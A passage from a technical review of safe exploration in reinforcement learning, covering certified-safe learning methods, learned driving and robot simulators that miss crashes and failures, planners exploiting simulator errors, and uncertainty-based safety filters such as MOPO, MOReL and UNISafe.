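They also counted the false next states left in the model. When the double integrator's agent had found the entire safe zone, the model had an average of zero per state-action pair inside the zone and 5.6 outside it, compared with about 12 outside in the runs that stalled. So safe data had removed roughly half of the uncertainty about unsafe actions, and the agent had no safe way to remove the rest.

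### Guarantees for larger problems

SEE assumes that the world has no randomness and that each run can start in any state. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) allows for noise and never resets the agent. The agent knows the constraints, such as the edges of a racetrack, but not exactly how its vehicle moves. It keeps every model consistent with its data and accepts a plan only if all of these models predict that the plan will obey the constraints and end in a known safe set.

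Among these plans, the agent picks one that at least one of the models predicts will lead through a poorly understood situation. That model could be wrong, and the vehicle may not get there. But it then ends up somewhere the model didn't predict, so the agent learns something either way.

Prajapat and colleagues call their goal maximum safe dynamics learning. They prove that after a finite number of plans, the agent can in effect certify every policy that is safe with a small tolerance to spare and is connected by a continuous series of safe policies to those it could already certify. With high probability, the agent never violates a constraint while learning. The tolerance can't be smaller than a limit proportional to the noise. They also assume a known bound on how irregular the dynamics are, and a starting set of states within which the agent can stay forever and steer between any two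 points.

SageDynX explores only as far as its task requires, because learning everything that is safe to learn can be wasteful. In tests with models of a drone following a heart-shaped path and a car on a racetrack, its total shortfall relative to a controller given the exact dynamics was about a tenth of that of two alternatives, one that didn't learn and one that explored first and did the task afterward. A simulator trained on SageDynX's data would be accurate where the task needs it, but might be inaccurate in other situations, including safe ones.

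As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *ACTSAFE*, certify whole policies instead of states. A new policy π is safe if it is close enough to a policy π′ that the agent has already certified:

P(π′) + D(π, π′) ≤ d

P(π′) is the highest average cost that π′ could incur under any plausible model, D is a bound on how much changing the policy could add, and d is the budget. This is the slope rule applied to policies instead of positions. As and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every policy the agent runs during learning stays within the budget on average. This constraint is soft unless the budget is zero.

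When ActSafe used Gaussian processes, it never violated the safety constraint while learning about a pendulum and a pole balanced on a cart. A version that used its best estimate instead of the worst case did violate the constraint. For tasks in which the agent sees only camera images, As and colleagues replaced the Gaussian processes with neural networks. An untrained network cannot usefully predict danger, so they first let the agent collect 200,000 steps of data without any penalty for unsafe behavior. ActSafe then committed far fewer violations than earlier methods, but its simulator may already have learned about some hazards from the violations in those first steps.

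*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) instead starts from a cautious policy that already works. Its method, SOOPER, lets the agent explore while keeping a running total of the cost. Before each action, SOOPER adds to this total a pessimistic estimate of the further cost if the agent took the action and then handed over to the cautious policy. If the sum reaches the budget, the cautious policy takes over. For example, with a budget of 25 and an accumulated cost of 15, the cautious policy takes over if the estimate is 10 or more.

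The exploring policy trains inside a learned simulator, where an episode ends whenever the cautious policy would have to step in. The exploring policy then receives a pessimistic estimate of the reward the cautious policy would earn from there, so it benefits from finding safe ways to do better. Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the constraint holds in every episode and the agent's average shortfall from the best safe policy shrinks toward zero.

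They also tested SOOPER on a real remote-controlled race car, which had to reach a goal behind three tires. The cautious policy came from a simulator based on physical equations. After training on the track, the car earned about twice the cautious policy's reward. It met the constraint throughout all five repetitions. SOOPER also met the constraint in an image-based version of the cart task, using a vision network trained beforehand under slightly different dynamics.

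These methods differ mainly in what someone has to supply before exploration begins.

| Method | What the agent learns | What it needs beforehand | Constraint during learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeMDP | Which states are safe | Effects of its actions, a safe start | Hard |
| SEE | Effects of its actions | A rough model that includes the truth | Hard |
| SageDynX | Effects of its actions | A safe set it can always return to | Hard |
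| ActSafe | Effects of its actions | At least one safe policy | Average cost |
| SOOPER | Effects of its actions | A cautious policy that works from any state | Average cost |

All five also assume some form of continuity, and except in SEE, the guarantees hold only with high probability.

### Predictions outside the certified set

*Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* (Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli, 2025) measures how well a safely trained model predicts the results of actions it was not allowed to try. In the paper's simulation, an object moves around a square arena under random disturbances that are strongest near one spot. The agent chooses two directions for the object to travel, and a controller then steers it back toward the start. The agent can try only choices that it estimates are likely enough to keep the object inside the arena and bring it back.

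After 1,000 rounds of exploration, Brogat-Motte and colleagues picked 1,000 choices at random and had the model predict each one's probability of staying safe. They repeated this with different limits on the permitted risk.

| Permitted risk | Mean squared error of predicted safety |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.70 |
| 30% | 0.52 |
| 50% | 0.37 |
| No limit | 0.002 |

Always predicting a probability of one half would give an error of at most 0.25, and all the restricted models did worse. The likely cause is that this type of model predicts a value near zero wherever it has no data, so it treats untried choices as almost certainly unsafe when many of them are safe.

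That default makes the agent miss opportunities but does not endanger it. Another simulator trained on the same data could just as easily predict by default that untried choices are safe. Brogat-Motte and colleagues guarantee their model's accuracy only for the choices it has certified.

### When the assumptions fail

An agent rarely knows the true Lipschitz constant. Yang and colleagues suggest starting with an overestimate and lowering it gradually, but never below the true value. They also describe estimating the constant from recorded data, by finding the steepest changes between pairs of transitions and extrapolating statistically to the steepest possible change. But if the data come only from safe places, the estimate can miss a steeper change in the hazard region. The robot on the slope would measure a fall of exactly 1 centimeter per meter wherever it went. If it used that as its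 limit and the bank dropped away at 9 meters, it would drive over the edge.

Some methods don't use an explicit constant. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) describes a version of SafeOpt that certifies settings from the Gaussian process alone, and *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) notes that other popular versions do the same. But someone still has to choose the Gaussian process's hyperparameters, which determine how quickly the function can change.

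Yang and colleagues point out that an agent remains safe even when its model omits the true outcome, as long as the worst case in the model is at least as bad as what really happens.

Safe exploration can't reach some safe options, even with perfect constants. If the robot could jump the trench, a small hop would land on the near side and a jump at full speed would land on the far side, but anything in between would end in the water. The robot couldn't work its way up from hops to full jumps through a series of safe attempts. Prajapat and colleagues exclude such disconnected policies from their guarantee because finding them could require trying unsafe ones. *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (2020) raises a related objection to SafeOpt and its successors, which can start from a single safe point but are not guaranteed to ever reach the best safe option.

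Abrupt changes are harder still. Turchetta and colleagues give a discontinuous safety margin as an example where no agent can guarantee safety without prior knowledge. Brogat-Motte and colleagues leave abrupt dynamics to future work, including those of systems that switch between kinds of motion, such as a walking robot when its foot meets the ground.

Contact with a hard object can be nearly discontinuous. Suppose pressing 1 millimeter into an object produces a force of 100 newtons, and the object breaks at 20 newtons. A valid Lipschitz constant would then be 100 newtons per millimeter. Even in empty air, where it measures no force, a robot hand could certify only the next 0.2 millimeters as safe, so it would need 500 measurements to move 10 centimeters. It could move faster with a stronger assumption than continuity, such as a physical equation for when contact occurs.

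The number of measurements also grows with the number of variables that describe the state. Prajapat and colleagues prove a lower limit on how many any method needs. For one common class of functions, the limit includes the factor

(B/ε)^(n/ν)

where n is the number of state variables, ν measures how smooth the dynamics are, B bounds their size and irregularity, and ε is the desired accuracy. With B/ε = 100 and ν = 2.5, this factor is about 40 for two variables and about 63,000 for six. It grows much more slowly for very smooth functions.

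Each image in SOOPER's cart task is 64 by 64 pixels, or 4,096 numbers. ActSafe and SOOPER compress images with neural networks and estimate uncertainty from the disagreement between several networks. Their safety proofs require the true dynamics to lie within the estimated uncertainty range, but nothing guarantees this for neural networks. Continuity is also a doubtful assumption for images, because black ice can look almost the same as a wet road.

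## What learned simulators predict when danger is missing from their data

Simulators differ in what they predict for a hazard region missing from their data. Brogat-Motte and colleagues' model made pessimistic predictions there, but simulators that generate video are often too optimistic. Most of their training recordings end well, and they tend to continue a dangerous scene as if it will end well too.

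### Crashes that driving simulators leave out

*Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models*, from a Wisconsin group, provides the clearest evidence. It points out that the usual driving datasets contain almost no collisions. Crashes are rare, nobody can safely stage them in large numbers, and the drivers who record the data resolve most conflicts before they become collisions.

The group collected 100 dashcam videos in which the car carrying the camera crashed. They gave each simulator one frame and the car's actual path, but no information about how other road users would move. The simulator then generated the next 25 frames. People who didn't know which simulator had made a video judged whether it showed a collision.

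The predictions began at four points, from 2 seconds to half a second before impact. Missing a crash 2 seconds ahead is understandable, because another driver might still swerve, but half a second ahead there is much less doubt. A car doing 50 km/h covers 7 meters in that time, and with the brakes described earlier it needs 14 meters to stop. Yet Vista and GEM, two existing driving simulators, still left out most of the crashes. The group trained its own simulator, the "neutral world model", on crash videos as well as ordinary driving.

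| Simulator | Real crashes predicted half a second ahead | False crashes in ordinary dashcam clips | False crashes in nuScenes clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vista | 9% | 2% | 1% or less |
| GEM | 12% | 2% | 1% or less |
| Neutral world model | 86% | 8% | 1% or less |

When Vista and GEM missed a crash, they most often made the camera car leave the path they had been given, for example by slowing down or stopping. The other vehicle also often kept pace with the car so that the gap never closed, or the scene froze. These three outcomes together accounted for nearly two-thirds of the 100 scenes for each simulator. In the remaining misses, the other road user changed course or speed, or faded from view. In one scene where a van crossed the car's path, Vista made the van vanish and GEM stopped the car.

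A simulated car that brakes when it shouldn't is a particular problem for a planner, because a planner evaluating what happens if the car keeps going gets a video of the result of braking.

A simulator could also score well on crashes by predicting one whenever a clip looks like dashcam footage. The neutral model raised false alarms on 4 of 50 ordinary clips (8%) from the same collection, which is evidence against this, though the sample is small. Even a 1% false-alarm rate would be a problem on the road. If one scene in a thousand led to a crash, a simulator with that rate that caught 86% of crashes would raise about 12 false alarms for every crash it caught.

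The group also tested whether better predictions lead to better choices. They took 200 scenes from the driving benchmark NAVSIM in which two driving policies proposed different paths and only one succeeded. Choosing between the paths with Vista's videos gave an average driving score of 0.637, compared with 0.783 for the neutral model's videos. Always picking the better path would have given 0.959.

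In a second test, a safety driver drove a research van toward a pedestrian dummy on a wheeled cart, which someone pulled across the van's path. The simulators had to choose between driving on and braking at 30 moments before the dummy started to cross and 30 moments during the crossing. Vista chose correctly at all 30 moments before the crossing, but it chose to drive on toward the dummy at 21 of the 30 during it. In one of its videos, the dummy stayed at roughly the same distance however long the van kept moving. The neutral model chose to brake at all 30 moments during the crossing, but it braked too early at 3 of the 30 before it. All 60 moments came from six trials, so they are not independent. The neutral model takes about 23 seconds to generate one video, which is far too slow for a moving car.

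Crash footage probably explains much of the neutral model's advantage, but the comparison doesn't isolate its effect. The training set had 6,194 crash clips, 1,745 ordinary clips from the same dashcam collection and 7,700 clips from nuScenes, a dataset of routine city driving. Training also gave extra weight to the parts of the image showing other road users. The 100 test crashes weren't in the neutral model's training set, but they came from the same dashcam collection, so the model had trained on similar footage.

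These logs also differ from an exploring agent's because they are safe through people's careful driving, not an algorithm's restrictions. People behave differently at the same junction, and some brake late or narrowly miss each other. An agent that always keeps a fixed margin might record fewer such moments, but a method like SafeOpt deliberately works its way to the edge of the safe set, where careful drivers seldom go. The 9% and 12% figures are therefore examples of how badly a simulator can do when crashes are missing from its data, not estimates for safe exploration.

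### Poor coverage and three kinds of hallucination

Hansen and Wang attribute such errors mainly to poor coverage. Their simulator compresses each image into a short code, predicts the next code from the current one and the action, and turns the result back into an image. They distinguish three kinds of hallucination, which arise at different points in this process:

- **Perceptual hallucination** occurs when the simulator misrepresents the scene before anything has moved. Given an unfamiliar maze, it may put the agent and the goal in the right places but draw the walls of a maze from its training data.
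- **Action-marginalized hallucination** occurs when the prediction hardly depends on the action. Hansen and Wang detect it by shuffling the actions among recordings. If the prediction error rises by less than 10%, they count the actions as ignored.
- **Scene-diverging hallucination** occurs when a longer prediction includes something physically impossible, such as a Pong ball that jumps back into play after a point.

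The vanishing van looks like the third kind, and the car that brakes on its own looks like the second.

Hansen and Wang tested three warning signals, including the disagreement between repeated runs described earlier. On about 9,000 held-out sequences, each signal's correlation with prediction error was about 0.8 in absolute value. This is good evidence that a simulator's own behavior can reveal where it is unreliable. But the sequences came from the same simulated tasks the simulator was trained on, and the simulator was small by current standards, with 350 million parameters.

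If poor coverage causes hallucination, better coverage should reduce it. The first remedy uses only existing data. Some tasks had far more recorded frames than others, so the researchers trained the simulator further while sampling every task equally often. All three warning signals fell, and the predictions became more sensitive to the action. Equal sampling helps with situations that are rare in the log, but an agent that has never entered the hazard region has no recordings of it to sample.

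The second remedy is to collect new data where the simulator is likely to be wrong. The agent considers several sequences of actions, and the simulator predicts the outcome of each. A warning signal scores the predictions, and the agent carries out the sequence with the *worst* score. The new recording shows what really happens in a situation the simulator handled badly.

Hansen and Wang tried this on ten tasks that were new to the simulator. They collected 50 recordings per task in several ways, trained the simulator further on each set, and measured how well a planner performed with it. A score of 1 is the best possible.

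| New recordings | Planner's score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.276 |
| An agent that does nothing | 0.163 |
| Random actions | 0.228 |
| Actions chosen to expose hallucination | 0.325 |
| Expert policy | 0.362 |
| People playing | 0.362 |

The planner had only three attempts per task, so the smaller differences may be noise. Still, adding recordings of an agent that did nothing seems to have been worse than adding no new recordings. Doing nothing is often the safest behavior, but a simulator can learn very little about actions from it.

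Seeking out hallucinations worked well here because nothing breaks in a simulated control task. A safety constraint forbids doing this near real danger. The methods in the previous section also send the agent to poorly understood situations, but only to those it has already certified as safe. A simulator's worst predictions may well be about situations just outside that certified set.

Data from other sources can fill part of the gap. Hansen and Wang compared their image compressor with four that other developers had trained on much larger collections. On the ten new tasks, all four reproduced the images far more accurately than Hansen and Wang's compressor did before it was trained further. A simulator could learn what a wrecked car looks like in this way, but not which actions wreck cars.

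### Data with one action per situation

A simulator may also learn to ignore the action, even in situations that appear thousands of times in its training data. *World Models Dream of Success* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proves that some datasets provide no training signal to use the action.

Suppose that each record consists of a situation x, an action a and an outcome y, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Suppose also that the agent always does the same thing in the same situation, so that a = π(x) in every record. Now take any predictor f(x, a) that uses the action, and build another that doesn't:

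h(x) = f(x, π(x))

For every record i in the data,

h(xᵢ) = f(xᵢ, π(xᵢ)) = f(xᵢ, aᵢ)

The two predictors agree on every record, so they have the same training error, even though h ignores the action entirely.

Suppose a driver brakes at every red light, so every red light in the log is followed by a stop. One simulator might learn that braking stops the car, and another might learn that red lights do. Both fit the log perfectly. If a planner then tries accelerating toward a red light, the second simulator predicts that the car will stop.

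A safety constraint can create this kind of data. At the last point where a car can still stop before hitting a truck, the constraint allows only hard braking. If the agent reaches that point a thousand times, its log will contain a thousand records of hard braking, all ending safely. In a sense this is still poor coverage, because the other actions are missing, and more visits under the same constraint will never add them.

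The proof shows only that a simulator *can* ignore the action without losing accuracy on its data. A simulator might still learn what brakes do from other situations, where the driver sometimes brakes and sometimes doesn't. The proof also doesn't cover data from an agent that varies its actions, and it deals with a simplified predictor of success and failure.

Xu and colleagues also prove that pairs of records can penalize a simulator for ignoring the action. Imagine that the data contain one situation twice, with an action that succeeded and another that failed. A predictor that ignores the action has to assign both the same probability of success. The best it can do is 50%, which gives a combined loss of at least

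2 log 2 ≈ 1.39

under the standard logistic measure of error. A predictor that uses the action can bring this loss as close to zero as it likes, if it is flexible enough. Near a real hazard, though, the failed half of the pair is the record that a hard constraint keeps out of the log.

### Robot simulators and failed tasks

Researchers have tested robot simulators on failures more often than they have tested driving simulators, because a robot can usually drop a cup without much harm. Xu and colleagues report that tests with the MiraBench benchmark showed an optimism bias in simulators that predict the results of robot actions. They borrowed the benchmark's ways of spoiling a successful action sequence, which include gripping too weakly, letting go too early and tilting the wrist, and ran the altered sequences in a conventional simulator to see which ones failed.

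Cosmos Policy, one of the models tested, chooses a robot's actions and also predicts future images and a value for how well the task will go. On one group of tasks, it gave 79% of the 484 failed sequences a value above 0.5. The average value was 0.601 for failed sequences and 0.603 for matching successful ones. Given one success and one failure at random, it would have given the success the higher value about half the time, no better than guessing.

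On another group of tasks, the same model was too pessimistic, giving low values to nearly all the failures but also to 99.7% of the successes. Its values barely distinguished failures from successes in either group. The second result would have looked excellent on a test that counted only missed failures.

The official training data also included failures, which made up 300 of its 2,000 records. They may have taught the model little about actions because the data seldom showed a success and a failure from the same starting point. That would fit the proof about pairs. Xu and colleagues later improved the model's discrimination by training it on altered versions of successful sequences.

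They found a similar problem on a physical robot arm. They adapted Ctrl-World, a video simulator, to the scene using only successful demonstrations. By an automatic measure, its predictions for 65 of 71 failed attempts to move a cup then looked more like success than failure. This was probably too harsh on the simulator. In a smaller set of 15 failures, the measure classified 13 predictions as successes, while a majority of human raters did so for 8.

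A simulator can correctly predict that a robot will fail but be wrong about how it will fail. In *WorldFailBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran the same robot policies in seven learned simulators and in a reference environment, usually a conventional simulator. They compared what kind of failure occurred, at which stage of the task it occurred, and which changes to the scene turned success into failure.

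In a task of arranging blocks by size, one policy failed while grasping the small block in 66% of its reference runs and while placing it in 16%. In the DreamDojo simulator, the figures were 6% and 46%. A developer who trusted DreamDojo would have worked on how the policy placed the block, when grasping was the more common failure.

Good agreement on success rates also did not guarantee good agreement on failures. The simulator that best tracked differences in success between policies had a correlation of 0.597 with the reference on that measure, but only 0.052 on the stages at which policies failed. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the reference runs, the correlations were 0.942 and 0.903, so chance variation explains little of the gap. PrimeSim's correct ranking of eight policies, described earlier, may therefore not mean that it predicts their failures well.

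The third comparison comes closest to testing where danger begins. Zhang and colleagues looked for small changes in the position, angle or size of an object that made a policy's success rate drop sharply. In one case, turning a bottle another 20 degrees reduced success from 100% to 0%. Four of the seven simulators predicted an improvement and one predicted no change. The other two predicted a drop of only 20 percentage points.

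Across 60 such pairs of scenes, the simulators underestimated the change in 95% of comparisons. That figure is partly due to selection, since the researchers kept only pairs with a large change in the reference environment. A simulator with an equally sharp boundary a few degrees further on would also seem to underestimate the change, though it would still mislead anyone who used it to find the boundary. The benchmark evaluates whole systems, so it doesn't show how much of the error came from missing failures in the training data.

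The main counterevidence is Prophet, a simulator that generated realistic failures after fine-tuning only on successes. *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* reports that Prophet's earlier training covered more than 31 million sampled trajectories from many robots and tasks. That data probably included similar situations with many different actions, which the proof suggests a simulator needs. In its developers' tests, Prophet also followed the given actions more closely than the other simulators did.

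Practicing inside Prophet raised policies' success on a real robot by 24 to 30%, so its predictions were at least accurate enough to learn from. But the evidence that it predicts failures is a set of example videos. A test of whether it does so reliably would need to measure how often it predicts failure when the real robot fails, and how often it predicts failure when the robot succeeds.

Most of these failures are failed tasks rather than hazards. A robot that misses a cup can try again while the camera keeps recording, so developers can easily record such failures, and some were already in the training data. Simulators that predict dropped cups poorly may do no better with crushed hands, which appear in far fewer recordings, but none of these tests measured that.

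### How planners exploit the errors

A planner can exploit a simulator's errors without detecting them. Suppose, for example, that the driver with the notebook wants to drive as fast as possible while still being able to stop within the distance she can see. In fog, with 10 meters of visibility, her straight line gives a maximum speed of about 42 km/h. The true limit is about 43, so the line works well.

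When the fog thins and she can see 40 meters, the line gives 110 km/h as the highest safe speed. She would actually need 67 meters to stop at that speed, and the true limit is 85 km/h. The line hasn't changed, but searching for the highest speed has taken her outside the range where it was accurate.

Automated planners search much harder than she does. Hansen and Wang's planner uses the cross-entropy method, which generates many sequences of actions, keeps those with the best predicted results, generates new ones similar to them, and repeats. Each round moves the search toward the sequences the simulator rates highest, whether or not those ratings are correct, as in the example of the 100 deadly ledges.

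*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a formal definition. Let J(π) be the value of policy π in the real environment and Ĵ(π) its value in the simulator. The simulator is exploitable if there are two policies π and π′ for which

J(π) > J(π′) but Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π)

In the example, driving at 85 km/h (π) is better in reality, but the line predicts that driving at 110 km/h (π′) is better.

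One might hope to build a simulator that is imperfect but never reverses a ranking. It could miss some differences between policies, for example, and rate them as equal. The paper's main theorem rules this out when the agent can adjust its policy freely. A simulator that never reverses a ranking must either rank all the policies exactly as reality does or give every policy the same value. (The theorem sets aside tasks in which every policy really is equally good.)

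The proof uses small changes to how often the agent takes each action in each state. If such a change raises the policy's value in reality but lowers it in the simulator, or the reverse, the policies before and after the change are a reversed pair. The harder part of the proof shows that if no such change exists for any policy, the two rankings must be identical. The theorem still holds if the agent considers only policies that are close to the best.

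It has limits, too. It covers environments with a finite number of states and actions, and it proves that a reversed pair exists without showing that a planner will find it or that the mistake would matter. The paper therefore also asks when *large* reversals are impossible. With rewards between 0 and 1 per step, no two policies can be reversed by more than ε in both reality and the simulator as long as the effective planning horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is no longer than

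H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

As before, γ is the discount on later rewards, and δ is the simulator's largest error, over all states and actions, in the probabilities of what happens next. If ε is 1, which is the most an agent can earn in one step, and δ is 1%, the safe horizon is 11 steps.

A single bad prediction about a hazard can shorten the safe horizon, however accurate the simulator is everywhere else. The delivery robot's simulator predicted a 0.1% chance of a fall when the true chance was 50%, which makes δ at least 0.499 and cuts the safe horizon to about 2.4 steps. If the robot has only safe data and no assumption connecting them to the ledge, δ could be as high as 1, the largest possible error. The formula then gives a safe horizon of 1 + ε, or 2 steps.

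This is a worst-case guarantee for every policy, including those that head for the ledge. If the robot compares only policies that never go near the ledge, a wrong prediction about it can't affect their ranking.

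## Treating unfamiliar states as dangerous

To compare only policies that avoid the ledge, a planner needs some sign that its simulator has no data there. It can then assume a bad outcome wherever that sign appears, an approach researchers call pessimism. Pessimism keeps the agent away from the gap in the simulator but doesn't fill it.

### How disagreement reveals missing data

The usual sign that a state is unfamiliar is disagreement within an ensemble, a group of models trained to predict the same quantity. The developer trains each model separately from a different random starting point, often on a different sample of the log. The models make nearly the same prediction where the log has plenty of data but tend to disagree where it has none, so the spread of their predictions serves as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

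Suppose a friend of the driver with the notebook fits a curve based on the square of speed to the same notes. At 40 km/h, the friend's curve and the driver's line differ by less than 20 centimeters. At 100 km/h, the curve gives 55 meters and the line gives 35. If the two friends treat any difference over 1 meter as a warning, they will distrust both predictions above about 55 km/h, without knowing which is right.

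Suppose the friend also draws a straight line, using only half of the notes. The two lines will be almost the same, and both will be about 20 meters short at 100 km/h. Disagreement measures only how far the models are from each other, so it misses any error they share, and models with the same design and data can easily share one.

### Penalties and dead ends

Two methods from 2020 set the pattern for using such a score. Both train the agent in a simulator learned from a fixed log, without collecting new data.

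Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, subtract a penalty from the reward:

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ · u(s, a)

Here u(s, a) estimates the simulator's error for that state and action, and λ sets how heavily that estimate counts. Yu and colleagues prove that if u is never smaller than the true error and λ is large enough, no policy looks better in the penalized simulator than it is in reality.

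On the delivery robot's shortcut, the simulator predicted a value of +4 instead of −495 because it underestimated the chance of a fall by 0.499. Suppose λ is 1,000, the loss from a fall. If u equals the 0.499 error, the penalized value is 4 − 499 = −495, which is correct. A much smaller score would also keep the robot off the ledge, since u = 0.01 already gives −6. But a firm ledge with the same score would also get −6, so the robot would avoid it too. And if every model in the ensemble had made the same error, u would be near zero and the robot would take the shortcut.

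No known score is certain to cover the true error. Yu and colleagues use the largest standard deviation that any model in the ensemble predicts, which they acknowledge has no theoretical guarantee. This score reflects randomness in the outcome as well as missing data, and it can miss disagreement between models. If one model predicts 35 meters, give or take half a meter, and another predicts 55 meters, give or take half a meter, the score is only half a meter. According to the overview *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), methods of this type typically measure disagreement instead.

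The penalty discourages unfamiliar actions without forbidding them, which can improve results. In one test, the log came from a simulated two-legged runner learning to run, and the new task was to jump while running. MOPO scored 4,017, compared with 1,809 for the best run in the log and 2,971 for a similar method without the penalty. MOPO did less well on some logs from a single half-trained policy, which Yu and colleagues attribute to a lack of variety in the actions. A tight safety constraint could similarly limit the variety of actions in a log.

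*MOReL* (2020) draws a hard line instead. As *A Survey on Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) sets it out, the practical version compares every pair of models in the ensemble and calls a state-action pair unknown if

max over i, j of ‖fᵢ(s, a) − fⱼ(s, a)‖ > τ

where fᵢ(s, a) is the next state that model i predicts and τ is a threshold. In the simulator, every unknown pair leads to an artificial state called HALT. The agent can never leave HALT, and it receives a large negative reward, −κ.

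Yu and colleagues consider their softer penalty an advantage because it lets the agent take a few risky actions and then return to familiar states. That holds when the risk is a lower score, but not when one risky action can wreck the robot.

Both ideas are still in use. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) adapts MOPO's penalty to train policies for real robots. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ends simulated runs at unfamiliar state-action pairs, much as MOReL does.

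The HALT state represents everything outside the data. A crumbling ledge, a flooded trench and a lawn that no robot has crossed all lead to it and earn −κ. The agent avoids the ledge, but the simulator contains no more information about ledges than before.

### UNISafe

In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) applied this kind of caution to robots that work from camera images. Their method, UNISafe, is a safety filter that checks each action proposed by another policy or by a person with a remote control, and replaces the action if it looks dangerous.

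UNISafe starts with a latent world model, a simulator that predicts short codes for images, as Hansen and Wang's does. The training recordings include some failures, such as toppled blocks, and a classifier learns to recognize failures from the codes. This isn't enough for hazards missing from the recordings. In one example, a simulator had no data on a car entering a certain rectangle. When the car's planned path led there, the simulator predicted that the car would jump to a safe place outside the rectangle.

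The second part is an ensemble that predicts the next code. Each model gives a range of possible codes, and the uncertainty score is

u = H(average of all the predictions) − average of H(each prediction)

where H is entropy, a measure of how spread out a prediction is. If all the models predict the same wide range, the two terms are equal and u is zero, because the spread reflects chance. If each model predicts a narrow range in a different place, their average is spread out and u is high.

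The score applies to the current code and the action together because the predicted code may look familiar, as it did when the car jumped. Seo and colleagues found that another measure of unfamiliarity caught 87% of unsafe states when applied to codes and actions together, but only 56% when applied to codes alone.

UNISafe sets the threshold τ for the score by a statistical method, conformal prediction. The developer holds back some recordings and notes, for each one, a level that nearly all of its scores stay below. With 99 recordings and a permitted false-alarm rate of 5%, the threshold is the 95th smallest of these levels. At least 95% of new recordings of the same kind should then have nearly all their scores below the threshold. This limits false alarms in familiar situations, but it doesn't guarantee that an unfamiliar situation will score above the threshold, and no recordings of unfamiliar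 situations exist to check that with.

The margin m then combines the two kinds of danger:

m = min{ ℓ(z), b · (τ − u) }

Here z is the code, ℓ(z) is the classifier's output, which is negative for a failure, and b is a positive constant. The margin is negative if the robot has failed or the situation is too unfamiliar. Using only simulated experience, UNISafe learns a safety value function V, which apart from discounting satisfies

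V = min{ m, max over a of V′ }

where V′ is the value after action a. V is the lowest margin the robot would reach if it acted as safely as it could. A negative V therefore means that it can no longer avoid both failure and unfamiliar territory.

When a policy proposes an action, the filter predicts the next code and checks its value, V. If V is above a small positive number, the robot takes the action. Otherwise it takes the fallback action, the one with the highest V.

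In simulation, a robot arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without dropping the top one. Seo and colleagues ran each version of the filter from 1,000 starting positions.

| Filter | Succeeded | Failed | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Avoids recorded failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| Avoids the unfamiliar only, trained on successes | 71% | 28% | 1% |
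| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| UNISafe with a score that includes chance | 54% | 18% | 28% |

The third row comes closest to an agent that has never seen a failure. In that row, caution about unfamiliar states prevented about a third of the failures, compared with about half for UNISafe, which also had recordings of failures. In the last row, a cruder score made the robot slightly safer but left over a quarter of its tasks unfinished.

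Seo and colleagues also tested UNISafe on a physical robot arm playing Jenga, a game of pulling blocks from a tower. They replayed 50 action sequences that had each toppled the tower. The tower fell less often with UNISafe than with a filter that avoided only recorded failures. The training data again included failures, in 90 of the 720 recordings.

UNISafe's ability to detect unsafe states depends heavily on the threshold. In a simulated driving task whose training data contained only safe runs, its value function correctly classified 95% of unsafe states, but only 43% when Seo and colleagues raised the threshold by 0.3.

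### When the whole ensemble is wrong

*When World Models Lie* reports a case in which UNISafe's ensemble gave no warning. A simulated car had to avoid obstacles on a course with a slippery patch, where it traveled 1.5 times as fast as in the 1,500 training recordings. UNISafe's score didn't noticeably change when the car entered the patch, and it stayed below the threshold until the car crashed. The models in the ensemble had agreed on a wrong prediction.

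A simulator's predictions can also drift from unfamiliar states back to familiar ones. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) studied the type of latent world model used in the Dreamer family of agents, which includes Dreamer 4's predecessors. They started 50-step predictions from unfamiliar states in four simulated control tasks and compared them with the actual results of the same actions. The ensemble's disagreement was high at first but quickly fell to the level seen in familiar states, while the error in the predicted body position kept growing.

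This is probably because the predictions drift toward codes that were common in training, where the models agree. These codes tend to come from successful behavior, which would explain why the simulator also overestimated the reward. Berger and colleagues contrast this with models that predict positions and speeds directly, whose long predictions become visibly unstable as the models disagree more. Their evidence for the drift is a set of plots, which they treat as suggestive.

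Disagreement was still informative at the first unfamiliar step. A filter may therefore catch the agent as it leaves familiar states, but a planner that sums disagreement over a long prediction may miss most of the error.

The alternative that *When World Models Lie* proposes looks at errors the simulator has already made. At each step, the filter compares the code it predicted with the code it gets from the new camera image. The distance between the two is the prediction error. From the errors so far, the filter sets a radius q, which grows when errors exceed it too often. It then evaluates the worst code within that radius of its next prediction ẑ:

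V̄(ẑ) = min of V(z) over all z with ‖z − ẑ‖ ≤ q

If this worst-case value is too low, the fallback action takes over. Similarly, a driver whose gentle stop takes longer than expected leaves more room before the next one. On the slippery patch, the prediction error jumped as soon as the car sped up, and the filter steered the car away from the obstacle in time.

UNISafe also worked on a physical arm that used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a trash can. When the camera images arrived late, it rescued many throws that would have missed, twice as many as the next best filter. It also rescued many throws when the arm jerked the tomato out of the pan, because it classified the movement as unfamiliar.

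This approach depends on the simulator making harmless errors before it makes a harmful one. It can make such errors on a slippery road, but with a ledge that looks like firm rock, its first error may lead to a fall. The filter also needs a value function that assigns low values near real failures. In the vase task, 1,286 of the 3,000 training recordings were failures. If all the recordings had been safe, even the worst code within the radius might have looked harmless.

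### Safe actions that filters refuse

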